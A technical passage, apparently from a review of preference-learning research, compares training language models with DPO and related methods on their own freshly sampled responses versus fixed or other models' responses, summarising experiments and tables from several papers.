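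The general result has the same shape. Let $R$ be the greatest distance the theory allows at the start, and let the rewards be bounded, so that $\beta$ can be about $1/R$. To come within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target, the two approaches need roughly the following numbers of comparisons, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors:

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

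Poor initial coverage multiplies the number of comparisons the offline learner needs to reach a given precision. It affects the on-policy learner mainly at the beginning. Once that learner's batches are large enough, its error shrinks by a constant factor per round until the batch size limits further improvement. The offline figure is a lower bound for the hardest cases and applies to any method that learns only from the starting policy's responses, including DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

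In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy DPO reached 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. The direction of this difference agrees with the theory, but the on-policy learner also received new labels in every round.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for relevant comparisons, but it supports the weak claim more than the strong one. Both approaches need about $C(R)$ comparisons before they can learn much. If the starting policy almost never gives a good response, its own samples contain little information about how to improve. This was the difficulty with answer C.

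Coverage is also measured against the target, and the learner's current behaviour matters only because it moves towards the target during training. Kim and colleagues point out that if another language model wrote the responses, the offline bound depends on that model's coverage instead of the starting policy's. Comparisons from a model already close to the target could therefore be more useful than the learner's own, even if the learner would rarely write such responses.

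Kim and colleagues' theory also provides a way to use comparisons planned before training. The sampler draws half its data from the current learner and half from a fixed distribution, which doesn't depend on the learner's behaviour and is designed to vary the features as evenly as possible. Two rounds of about $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons each are then enough, however poor the initial coverage. Designing the fixed distribution requires calculations for every prompt, and they did not test it on language models.

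*PILAF* (2025) proposes a sampling rule that stays closer to the learner. For some pairs, it draws both responses from the current policy. For the others, it draws one response from a version of that policy shifted slightly away from the reference policy and the other from a version shifted slightly towards it. These two responses differ along the direction in which training has been moving the learner, so the judge's answer shows whether to continue that way.

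In tests with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, this rule produced policies with higher rewards and lower KL divergence than the other sampling rules tested. When judges labelled a new batch after each pass through the data, it reduced labelling and computing costs by more than 40%. A pair chosen to contrast along the learner's direction of change can thus be more useful than a pair of ordinary samples, even though both pairs are close to the learner's current behaviour.

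## Experiments that separate relevance from quality and quantity

Relevance, response quality, label accuracy and the gap between the two responses in a pair tend to vary together. To isolate the effect of relevance, researchers have to change it while holding the others as steady as they can.

The most systematic attempt is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind. They asked why a learner that keeps writing new responses ends up better than one that trains on a fixed set, even though both depend on the same original judgements. They listed possible explanations, such as the variety or quality of the data, and tested each one.

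### The same loss with fixed or fresh responses

The researchers used four public sets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels. A preference model reads two responses together and predicts which one a judge would prefer, whereas a reward model scores them one at a time. They then used the golden model in place of people to relabel every pair in the dataset and later to evaluate the trained learners.

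Two versions of training started from these relabelled pairs. In the offline version, a 770-million-parameter learner trained on them directly. In the online version, a second preference model of the same size, the proxy, first trained on the pairs. The learner then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the learner was updated on that choice. At 32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps, the online learner trained on 128,000 pairs of its own responses.

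Both versions minimised the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). If $m$ is the margin from the DPO loss, the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\big(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the learner reaches that margin when its odds of giving the chosen response over the rejected one are about 150 times the reference policy's.

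The online learner got no extra judgements from people or from the golden model. The proxy labelled new responses by extrapolating from the old labels, so any advantage had to come from the fresh responses. The offline learner had more accurate labels because they came from the golden model, which also scored the final test. The proxy was only about 70% to 90% accurate on its training pairs and became less accurate as the learner moved away from them. If label accuracy had decided the outcome, the offline learner should have won.

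Comparing only the final policies could still mislead, because one may have moved further from the starting model than the other. In both versions, performance first rose with KL divergence and then fell, the usual pattern of overoptimization. The DeepMind researchers therefore compared many intermediate policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The golden model judged each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts against those of a fixed comparison model, which had been trained online with the golden model as the judge.

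At the same KL divergence, the online learner generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Better tuning doesn't explain the advantage, since the researchers tried various learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths offline but only one setting online. The online version needed more computing to train the proxy and to write new responses at every step.

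Before preference training, the learner in this experiment was trained to imitate both responses in every pair of the offline data, so it began by writing text much like those responses. The difference between the two versions therefore mainly reflects how the fixed data lose relevance as the learner changes.

### Replaying the learner's own data in a different order

The online learner also saw many new responses from every stage of its training, so it may have done better because it had more data or more varied data. To test this, the researchers saved every pair it had trained on, with the proxy's labels, and trained a second learner on them from the same starting point.

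When the pairs arrived in their original order, the second learner's training was almost identical to the first's, as expected, because every update was the same. Achieving this took some care, since losing one or two batches made the two runs diverge drastically.

The researchers then shuffled the pairs. The second learner had the same responses, labels and number of pairs, but at its first step it might train on a response from the end of the first learner's training. The researchers tried several settings for the second learner, but overall it did little better than a learner trained on the original offline data.

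This is unusually direct evidence for relevance. Shuffling broke the match between each pair and the learner's behaviour at the time, but left the quality, accuracy, variety and quantity of the data unchanged, so none of these alone can explain the online learner's advantage. The proxy's labels alone cannot explain it either, because the second learner had them too.

However, it also changed how response quality varied over training. The first learner improved as it trained, so the original sequence ran from poor responses to good ones. A learner given poor responses late in training might lose some of its gains. A cleaner test would use responses from a different model that improved at the same pace, which would keep the progression from poor to good but remove the match with the learner.

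The preference data did not have to match the learner's current behaviour exactly. When the researchers shuffled the pairs slightly, performance at a given KL divergence stayed about the same, but it dropped considerably when they shuffled them more.

On Chatbot Arena, the second learner came close to the online result even when the data was fully shuffled. Whether the dataset contained the right responses seems to have mattered more there than when the learner saw them. Developers would still need fresh sampling, though, because an online learner has to produce the dataset before it can be shuffled.

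### Better responses and wider gaps

Another possibility is that the original responses were not good enough. The DeepMind researchers built three new datasets from the same prompts, with responses from the starting model, the online learner after 800 steps, and the online learner after 4,000 steps, respectively. The golden model labelled all of them. The table compares these datasets with the original one. The size of the gap in the last row is inferred from the fact that one policy wrote both responses.

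| Source of the two responses | Responses close to the starting model | Response quality | Gap within pairs | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Lowest | Ordinary | Hard to beat |
| Starting model and 800 steps | One | Middling | Wide | Similar to the original, with the order depending on the task |
| 800 steps and 4,000 steps | Neither | High | Wide | Worse than with one response from the starting model |
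| 4,000 steps for both | Neither | Highest | Probably small | Slightly better than no preference training |

The last row is the most direct test of response quality. The policies that wrote these responses won very often, and the labels were accurate by the standard of the test. Yet a learner trained on them for 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the starting model, and its win rate stayed low. High response quality therefore did not make up for a lack of relevance. The result also weakens the objection about shuffling, because this dataset contains few poor responses that the learner could see at the wrong time.

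The failure surprised the researchers because it conflicts with how they read the theory of IPO. If a policy $\mu$ writes the data, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu \mid x)/\beta}$$

where $P(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. The researchers took this to predict a policy that improves on $\mu$. Their learner remained far worse than $\mu$. They suspect that the theory breaks down because it assumes $\mu$ could give any response at all, while a real policy concentrates on a small part of the possible responses.

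The formula guarantees less than this reading suggests, because with $\beta = 0.1$ it changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That is a small change for long texts, so the ideal solution need not beat a strong $\mu$. But the online learner improved a great deal with the same $\beta$, so this limit can't be the whole explanation.

The failure could also have come from a small difference in quality within each pair, since two answers from one strong policy are often about equally good. Pairing answers from the policy at 800 and 4,000 steps addresses this, because the later policy was clearly better. These pairs didn't improve the results, so a clear difference in quality was not enough when neither answer resembled the learner's own.

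Replacing the 4,000-step response with one from the starting model made the data much more useful, although it lowered the average quality. The researchers suggest that the learner could then make at least one solid improvement on its starting behaviour, as an online learner does in its first steps. If the golden model usually rejected the starting model's response, as it presumably did, the result fits Ren and Sutherland's analysis of squeezing, in which lowering a response's probability does less harm when the learner already gives that response often.

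These comparisons isolate relevance less well than the shuffling test does. The better responses came from policies that had moved further from the starting model, so no dataset combined the highest quality with high relevance. Quality and contrast did not make up for low relevance here, but the results don't show how much quality adds when relevance stays the same.

### Learners that rank well and write badly

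Direct methods such as DPO and IPO train the policy to rank pairs of responses. The policy ranks higher whichever response has gained more probability relative to the reference policy. The proxy ranked pairs more accurately than an offline learner of the same size, which suggests that offline learners might write better responses if they ranked pairs more accurately.

The measurements did not support this. Offline learners ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online learners scored slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online learners wrote better responses. Among the offline learners, ranking accuracy was only weakly correlated with win rate.

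The DeepMind researchers attribute this to the changing data. An online learner gets slightly better at ranking its latest responses, but then its responses change, so it never masters any fixed set. Even so, probability keeps shifting towards better responses. An offline learner can master its fixed set largely through likelihood displacement. The chosen responses lost probability in every version of the experiment, but they lost the most in offline training.

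These results help explain how fresh responses can be useful even when the preference judgements are old. The proxy learns enough from the old comparisons to evaluate new responses, and the online learner uses those evaluations to adjust its current behaviour. An offline learner can fit the same comparisons without learning what to change in its own writing.

### Where the advantage of fresh responses shrinks

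The DeepMind experiments also included a simpler loss, best-of-two, which makes the better response in each pair more likely without directly making the rejected one less likely. Fresh data mattered less with this loss. On Chatbot Arena, the original fixed data worked about as well as fresh responses, and slightly better at high KL divergence. On the other two tasks, fresh responses still did better than the original data, but the shuffled copy of the online data now worked about as well as fresh responses.

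So the order of the data mattered mainly when training lowered the probability of responses, which is consistent with the squeezing effect. A learner that only imitates good responses avoids that effect. But the shuffled responses came from a learner with the same starting point, so this result doesn't show that imitating an unrelated model would work as well.

Larger learners also depended less on the order of the data. The DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment with learners of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and compared each method's near-best results. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled data came much closer to matching online training as the learner grew. Training on the original offline data also caught up, but more slowly, and it was unclear whether the gap would ever close. The results for Chatbot Arena were less clear.

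This trend could matter because many developers now train models far larger than 11 billion parameters. But the researchers kept the proxy at 770 million parameters throughout, so its errors may have held back the larger online learners. They expect a larger proxy to improve online training and widen the gap again. They also used smaller batches and fewer training steps for the larger learners, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

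### When the best responses are rare

Several experiments support Tajwar and colleagues' conclusion that fresh responses help most when the reference policy rarely gives the best ones. The simplest used an artificial language of 100 tokens. Each prompt was one token long and each response was ten, so each prompt had $10^{20}$ possible responses. The learner received the exact reward, which removed any effect of inaccurate labels or an imperfect reward model.

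One experiment used two reward functions. The first gave the highest reward to responses that the reference policy rarely produced, and the second to responses close to its most common ones. The learner repeatedly wrote a batch of responses and imitated the best of them. With a larger batch, more of the updates used responses from an older version of the learner, so batch size controlled how stale the data were.

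Small, frequent batches worked better under both rewards when the total number of samples was the same. But stale data did much less harm when the best responses were already common.

The same pattern appeared in language models that learned to write responses of a certain length. One task rewarded the shortest responses, and another rewarded responses with a length close to 203, the average in the dataset. The learners trained with PPO on a reward model fitted to comparisons of length. Each update used 64 responses, and the learner wrote between 64 and 256 at a time. When it wrote 256, the last 64 were only three updates old by the time it trained on them.

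Even this slight staleness slowed progress towards short responses. Batches of 64 and 128 raised the learned reward faster than batches of 192 and 256 and led to shorter responses. When the target was the average length, which the starting model already produced, batch size made almost no difference. Two other training algorithms gave broadly similar results, apart from some unstable runs.

The DeepMind finding that mild shuffling did little harm doesn't contradict this. The DeepMind researchers compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, while Tajwar and colleagues compared policies after the same number of updates. With slightly stale data, a learner may pass through much the same policies but need more updates to reach them.

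A rough calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose the lengths of a model's responses are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. About one response in 740 is then shorter than 50 words. Once training has lowered the mean to 120 words, about one in 12 is that short. A learner that samples again at this point gets many very short responses, whereas its original samples contain hardly any. If the target were 200 words, the original samples would already include plenty of good examples.

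In a further test, Tajwar and colleagues made the labelled comparisons much less like the learner's behaviour by cutting 95% of the responses to random, mostly short lengths and leaving the other 5% as the starting model had written them. The task was again to write as briefly as possible. Fresh sampling gave an even larger advantage in the learned reward than in the earlier test with short responses.

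The learner in this test did learn from comparisons mostly unlike its own initial responses, which counts against the strong claim. But the test was an easy case because the reward model only had to learn that shorter is better, which applies to long and short responses alike. A judge's taste in summaries or advice is harder to extrapolate, and the proxies in the DeepMind experiments became less accurate as their learners changed.

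To check that the effect was not specific to length, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training models to follow instructions. A strong reward model labelled pairs of responses from the starting model. Two algorithms did better when they updated more consistently on fresh responses. Because those pairs already came from the starting model, the benefit here too came from what the learner wrote later.

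Developers can also reuse responses they have already sampled. In the task with short responses, PPO worked about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, probably because it limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed too much since the learner wrote them. A method that imitated the best responses has no such limit. It improved with a second update on each batch, but too many repetitions kept the learner close to its older behaviour.

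Tajwar and colleagues also combined fresh sampling with DPO. The learner wrote several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the learner on the resulting pairs. On both tasks that rewarded short responses, this method converged faster and to a better result than either PPO or DPO on the fixed comparisons. On the task that targeted the average length, all the methods did about equally well.

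### Stronger models' responses in safety training

In the DeepMind experiments, the better responses came from later versions of the learner. Developers often take them from a stronger model instead. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several such sources for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. They took six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained each with DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset.

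In three of the datasets, a reward model picked the best and the worst response from a set of candidates. The candidates came from the learner alone, from six models of similar size including the learner, or from eleven models including much larger ones and GPT-4o. Another dataset used the original pairs with human labels. In the remaining datasets, the chosen response always came from a stronger source and the rejected one from the learner.

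The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that drew the most harmful kind of answer, as judged by GPT-4o. Lower numbers are better.

| Learner | Learner's own responses | Pool of six models | Pool of eleven models | Original human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o chosen, learner rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 39 | 25 | 22 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 26 | 30 | 27 | 56 |
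| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 25 | 52 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27 | 45 | 30 | 35 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 66 |
| Average | 14 | 28 | 22 | 26 | 54 |

Training on the learner's own responses produced the safest version of each of the six models. Some of the worst safety results came from pairing GPT-4o's responses with the learner's, or from taking the chosen responses from larger open models or the human-labelled dataset. The source of the data made very little difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, every method averaged between 56% and 58% on these tests.

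Pairs in which one response came from the learner worked much worse than the human-labelled pairs, in which neither response did, so low relevance can't explain the whole pattern. This also differs from the DeepMind result, where drawing one response from the starting model was enough to make a dataset useful.

Wang and colleagues think the problem is that the chosen and rejected responses were too easy to tell apart. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the learner's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps. The learner may therefore have learned to tell the responses apart by style instead of safety. Three separate changes to the responses did not solve the problem. The rate of harmful answers was 51% before, 49% when the responses were matched for length, 60% when stray formatting was removed and 53% when the responses were matched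 for how well they addressed the prompt.

Inaccurate labels are another possible cause. When a stronger source always supplies the chosen response, the learner's response is labelled worse even if it is a good refusal, and training then makes that refusal less likely. The learners had already been trained on examples from the safety dataset, so some of their responses were probably safe. A reward model that compares the candidates can avoid at least some of these labelling errors.

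The best evidence for relevance is therefore in the columns where a reward model chose both responses. The average rate of harmful answers was 14% with the learner's own responses, 28% with the pool of six models and 22% with the pool of eleven. Some of the individual differences could be due to chance, since a rate near 30% measured on 100 requests has a standard error of almost five points. But the learner's own responses gave the lowest rate for every model. The larger pool should also have contained better responses, so low quality is unlikely to explain the results. Differences in style between the models in a pool could still explain them.

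In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, by contrast, training on the learner's own responses backfired because most pairs contained two similar refusals. Wang and colleagues paired the best and worst of several responses, which made a meaningful difference between them more likely. They also found that safety was best when chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to tell apart. Both results suggest that training on a learner's own responses works well only if the paired responses differ in the behaviour that the training is meant to change.

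### A weaker model as the other source

*CroCo* (2026) tested provenance, meaning which model wrote the responses, by changing the source for a whole training procedure. For each of 20,000 prompts, a model wrote 64 responses, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was chosen, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average was rejected. EuroLLM-9B trained with DPO either on pairs of its own responses or on pairs from the smaller model aya-3B.

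The table shows how many points EuroLLM-9B gained or lost on a set of language and knowledge tests after training on either one language at a time or all seven together.

| Language tested | Own pairs, one language | aya-3B's pairs, one language | Own pairs, all languages | aya-3B's pairs, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
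| English | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The results are less decisive than *CroCo*'s conclusion about provenance suggests. EuroLLM-9B's own pairs worked better in 10 of the 14 settings, but aya-3B's pairs produced gains in eight settings and worked better in both Danish settings. The average change was about +0.55 points with the model's own pairs and +0.14 with aya-3B's.

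Most of that difference comes from the gain of 3.6 points on Italian. Without that setting, the averages are about +0.32 and +0.19. The Italian gain comes mostly from one of three tests, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. In Danish, nearly all of the 1.7 points that aya-3B's pairs added come from one test, where the score rose from 45 to 56. Such large changes on single tests suggest that much of the variation is noise.

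The two sources also differed in quality. The reward model scored aya-3B's responses lower on average than EuroLLM-9B's in every language, and before training aya-3B also did worse on the tests in all seven languages. In Danish, for example, its test score was 48.4 and EuroLLM-9B's was 65.0. EuroLLM-9B was therefore learning from responses that came from another model and were also worse than its own, and either property could explain the smaller gains.

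The responses may also have differed in variety. The experimenters sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token, so aya-3B's 64 responses to a prompt were probably more alike, which could have narrowed the gap between chosen and rejected responses. *CroCo* reports a similar spread of scores for the two models, but that spread combines different prompts, so it doesn't show how much the responses to a single prompt varied.

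A further test in *CroCo* does not support the idea that fresher data are always better. On Danish, DPO on a fixed set of EuroLLM-9B's own responses raised the average score by about 0.6 points. An online version that kept sampling new responses stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The paper suggests that the online learner exploited the reward model's errors. The test is weak evidence against the DeepMind results because it covered only one language and the online version chose from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

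Reversing the roles would better test whether it matters which model wrote the responses. EuroLLM-9B's responses, sampled at the same temperature, would generally be better than aya-3B's. If aya-3B still gained more from training on its own responses, lower quality in EuroLLM-9B's could not explain the difference.

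## When responses from other models teach more

Early in training, a learner's own responses are highly relevant, but they may all be poor. From such pairs, it learns which mistake is less serious but little about how to answer well. Comparisons between better responses from other models might then teach it more, even though it would rarely write such responses itself.

### Two rounds of training in every order

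In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models learned more from other models' responses than from their own, while others did not. They trained three models with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned from both example answers and human preferences. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, had only imitated example conversations.

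Each model went through two rounds of training on prompts from UltraFeedback. In an off-policy round, it trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs, which come from a pool of 17 models ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker systems. In an on-policy round, it wrote two responses to each prompt and then trained on those. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs, including UltraFeedback's, so both kinds of round used the same judge. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

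| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others' responses | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |
| Own, then others' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Others', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Others', then others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. These were more relevant, but they were also better, with PairRM ranking them above UltraFeedback's in 62% of comparisons. Relevance alone may therefore not explain the larger gain.

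Zephyr's first round is the strongest counterexample to the weak claim so far. Zephyr gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback and 5.6 from its own responses. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, however, it gained more from its own responses (12.5 points) than from UltraFeedback (3.0).

The order of the rounds mattered. Zephyr reached 33.3% when UltraFeedback came first and 22.2% when it came second. Before any preference training, PairRM ranked Zephyr's responses above UltraFeedback's in 40% of comparisons. After the UltraFeedback round, this rose to 66%, so Zephyr had much better responses of its own to learn from. Similarly, in the earlier example with four answers, training on the rare pair made good answers common enough to matter.

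Phi-2 lost 1.6 points on its own responses, but this is weak evidence. Its results all lie within about two points of each other, and a 5% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

### Two proposed stages

Sun and colleagues explain these results with the alignment stage assumption. In the preference injection stage, a learner has learned little about which responses the judge prefers and seldom writes any that would score well. It needs diverse responses that cover a wide range of what the judge accepts and rejects. In the preference fine-tuning stage, the learner can already produce good responses and benefits most from high-quality data. On this account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage throughout, Phi-2 stayed in the injection stage, and Zephyr moved from injection to fine-tuning during its round on UltraFeedback.

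To test the assumption, Sun and colleagues gave Zephyr pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written. Like UltraFeedback's pairs, these were off-policy for Zephyr, but their quality was higher. In a length-controlled comparison, GPT-4-turbo preferred a randomly chosen Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time.

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain at the start | Zephyr's gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
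|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

At the start, Llama-3's pairs added less than half as much as UltraFeedback's, although Llama-3's responses were better. They also added no more than Zephyr's own pairs, although Llama-3 was a much stronger model. Neither quality nor relevance can explain the results in this column, so UltraFeedback must have had some other advantage.

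Sun and colleagues think UltraFeedback taught the learner more because it was more diverse. They measured diversity by the difference between the log-probabilities the learner gave the chosen and rejected responses. This difference fluctuated widely during training on UltraFeedback but stayed close to zero on pairs from a single model. However, the measure compares the two responses in a pair, so it can't distinguish a varied dataset from one with large contrasts within each pair. UltraFeedback has both variety and large contrasts. In each pair, the chosen response is the one GPT-4 rated best of four, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three.

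The small gain from the second UltraFeedback round may be due to repetition, since that round appears to have reused the first round's pairs. Repetition can't explain why Llama-3's pairs, which were new to Zephyr both times, helped more after the first UltraFeedback round than before it. That result fits the idea that quality becomes more useful later.

Relevance seems to matter in this column too. Llama-3's responses and Zephyr's new ones were about equally good by PairRM's standard, beating UltraFeedback's in 62% and 66% of comparisons respectively. Yet Zephyr gained about four points more from its own responses than from Llama-3's. This advantage disappears without the correction for length, as the two versions of Zephyr then had win rates of 37.0% and 36.9%.

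### Predicting which data will help

Sun and colleagues propose a boundary measurement algorithm for finding a learner's stage before a round of training. It uses 2,000 prompts, each with two responses already in the dataset. The learner writes two more responses to each prompt, and the judge compares each of these with each of the dataset's, making four comparisons per prompt. If the learner wins more than half of all the comparisons, the developer should train it on its own responses, and otherwise on the dataset. The test takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of training.

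The justification starts from an ideal policy, $\pi_G$, whose probabilities reproduce the judge's preferences:

$$P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Sun and colleagues prove that only one policy, $\pi_G$, fits a given judge. If the judge prefers one response to another three times in four, $\pi_G$ gives the preferred response three times as often as the other. They look for the data source closest to $\pi_G$, which is the one whose probabilities most often rank two responses in the same order as $\pi_G$ does.

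Nobody can calculate the probabilities that the source models behind a mixed collection such as UltraFeedback give to responses, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. They could check this for the learners, and it held in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Under that assumption, a source agrees with $\pi_G$ exactly when the judge prefers its response, so the measure reduces to a count of wins.

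This count measures quality but not diversity, which a learner is supposed to need in the injection stage. In the control experiment, Llama-3's pairs and Zephyr's own responses worked equally well, but the algorithm would almost certainly have recommended Llama-3's if it had compared the two.

The developer calculates the score before training, so it can predict which kind of data will work better. Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, bringing the total to 15 choices between the two kinds of data across five models. The score predicted the better kind in 14 of them. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses 58% of the time, but training on UltraFeedback then added 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for training on its own responses. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with another preference loss, SLiC-HF,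 the score was right in eight cases out of nine. In the ninth, it favoured Llama-3's own responses, but training on them reduced the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

The record is less impressive than it sounds, since nine of the 15 choices concern Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, which never reached a win rate of 10%. A simpler rule would have been right all 15 times: use the learner's own responses once its win rate passes 20%. Although that rule was chosen with the results already known, its success suggests that the score may measure little more than how capable the learner already is.

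### Pairs from a much stronger model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *InCo-DPO* that a close relative of Zephyr reached a clearly higher win rate when trained on preference pairs from a far stronger model than on pairs of its own responses, whereas Llama-3's better responses did little for Zephyr at first. The learner was another Mistral model that had only been trained to imitate example conversations. It wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM picked the best and the worst to form a pair. The stronger model's pairs came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by the same procedure.

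The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Qwen2.5-72B is about nine times the size of Llama-3 8B. Choosing the best and worst of five responses also produces a wider gap in scores than labelling a random pair. If the scores of a model's responses follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of five differ by 2.3.

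Wang and colleagues found that models with more thorough earlier training improved slightly more when trained on their own responses than on Qwen's. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.6% to 48.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with its own pairs and to 46.9% with Qwen's. Gemma-2-9B rose from 47.9% to 68.4% with its own and to 65.8% with Qwen's. The choice of outside model made a larger difference. Gemma-2 reached only 57.2% with pairs from Athene-70B, another strong model.

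The Llama-3 result is powerful evidence against the strong claim, because Qwen's pairs produced 95% of the improvement even though Llama-3 was much less likely to write Qwen's responses than its own. Wang and colleagues measured this likelihood with Zhou and colleagues' normalised weight, which is close to 1 for a learner's own text. It averaged 1.01 for Llama-3's own responses and 0.60 for Qwen's. The weight is an average per token, so the difference compounds. Over 200 tokens, a typical Qwen response is roughly $10^{45}$ times less likely than one of Llama-3's own, after allowing for how predictable the wording is.

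This also changes how to interpret Sun and colleagues' result for Llama-3, in which UltraFeedback added only a third as much as the model's own responses. Most of that difference probably came from the lower quality of UltraFeedback's responses, since high-quality unfamiliar responses worked almost as well as Llama-3's own.

### Letting a stronger model begin the answer

Wang and colleagues wanted responses with Qwen's quality and the learner's own wording. In their method, InCo-DPO, Qwen generates the first few tokens of a response, usually two to eight, and the learner completes it. The learner does this five times for each prompt. ArmoRM picks the best and worst of the five responses, and the learner trains on that pair with ordinary DPO.

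In one example, a prompt asked for a specific event. On its own, the learner declined to describe one, but when the response began with "A few years ago", the learner went on to describe an event in detail. It could write such an answer but seldom started one, so a few unfamiliar words were enough to produce a much better response in its own style.

An early check had suggested that this would work. ArmoRM's score for the first 100 tokens of a response correlated at 0.81 with its score for the full response, although this figure is somewhat too high because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens.

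Wang and colleagues also had the learner rewrite Qwen's complete answers in its own words. The table compares all four sources of pairs for Gemma-2-9B. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Source of the pairs | Average reward | Weight under the learner | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
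| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, rewritten by Gemma-2 | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| Begun by Qwen2.5-72B, continued by Gemma-2 | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

The bottom three rows have almost the same average reward, and their performance rises steadily with the weight. The top and bottom rows have nearly the same weight, and the pairs with the higher reward work better. Relevance and quality therefore each added several points here when the other stayed about the same.

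The separation isn't perfect, because the learner sampled its continuations at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for its ordinary responses, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of opening tokens that worked best. Temperature explains only part of the gain, since continued responses still gave 70.6% on AlpacaEval 2 when sampled at 0.8. Openings of two to ten tokens gave the best results. The reward rose quickly over the first ten tokens and slowly after that, while the weight kept falling.

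The method also worked on two smaller models. Their results suggest that size alone doesn't determine when a learner needs another model's responses. Gemma-2-2B reached 50.4% with its own pairs, 50.7% with Qwen's and 56.1% with continued responses. It is much smaller than the Mistral model that benefited from Qwen's pairs, but its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. SmolLM2, with only 135 million parameters, did slightly better on its own pairs than on Qwen's, but all its win rates were close to 1%.

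### Mixing the two kinds of pairs

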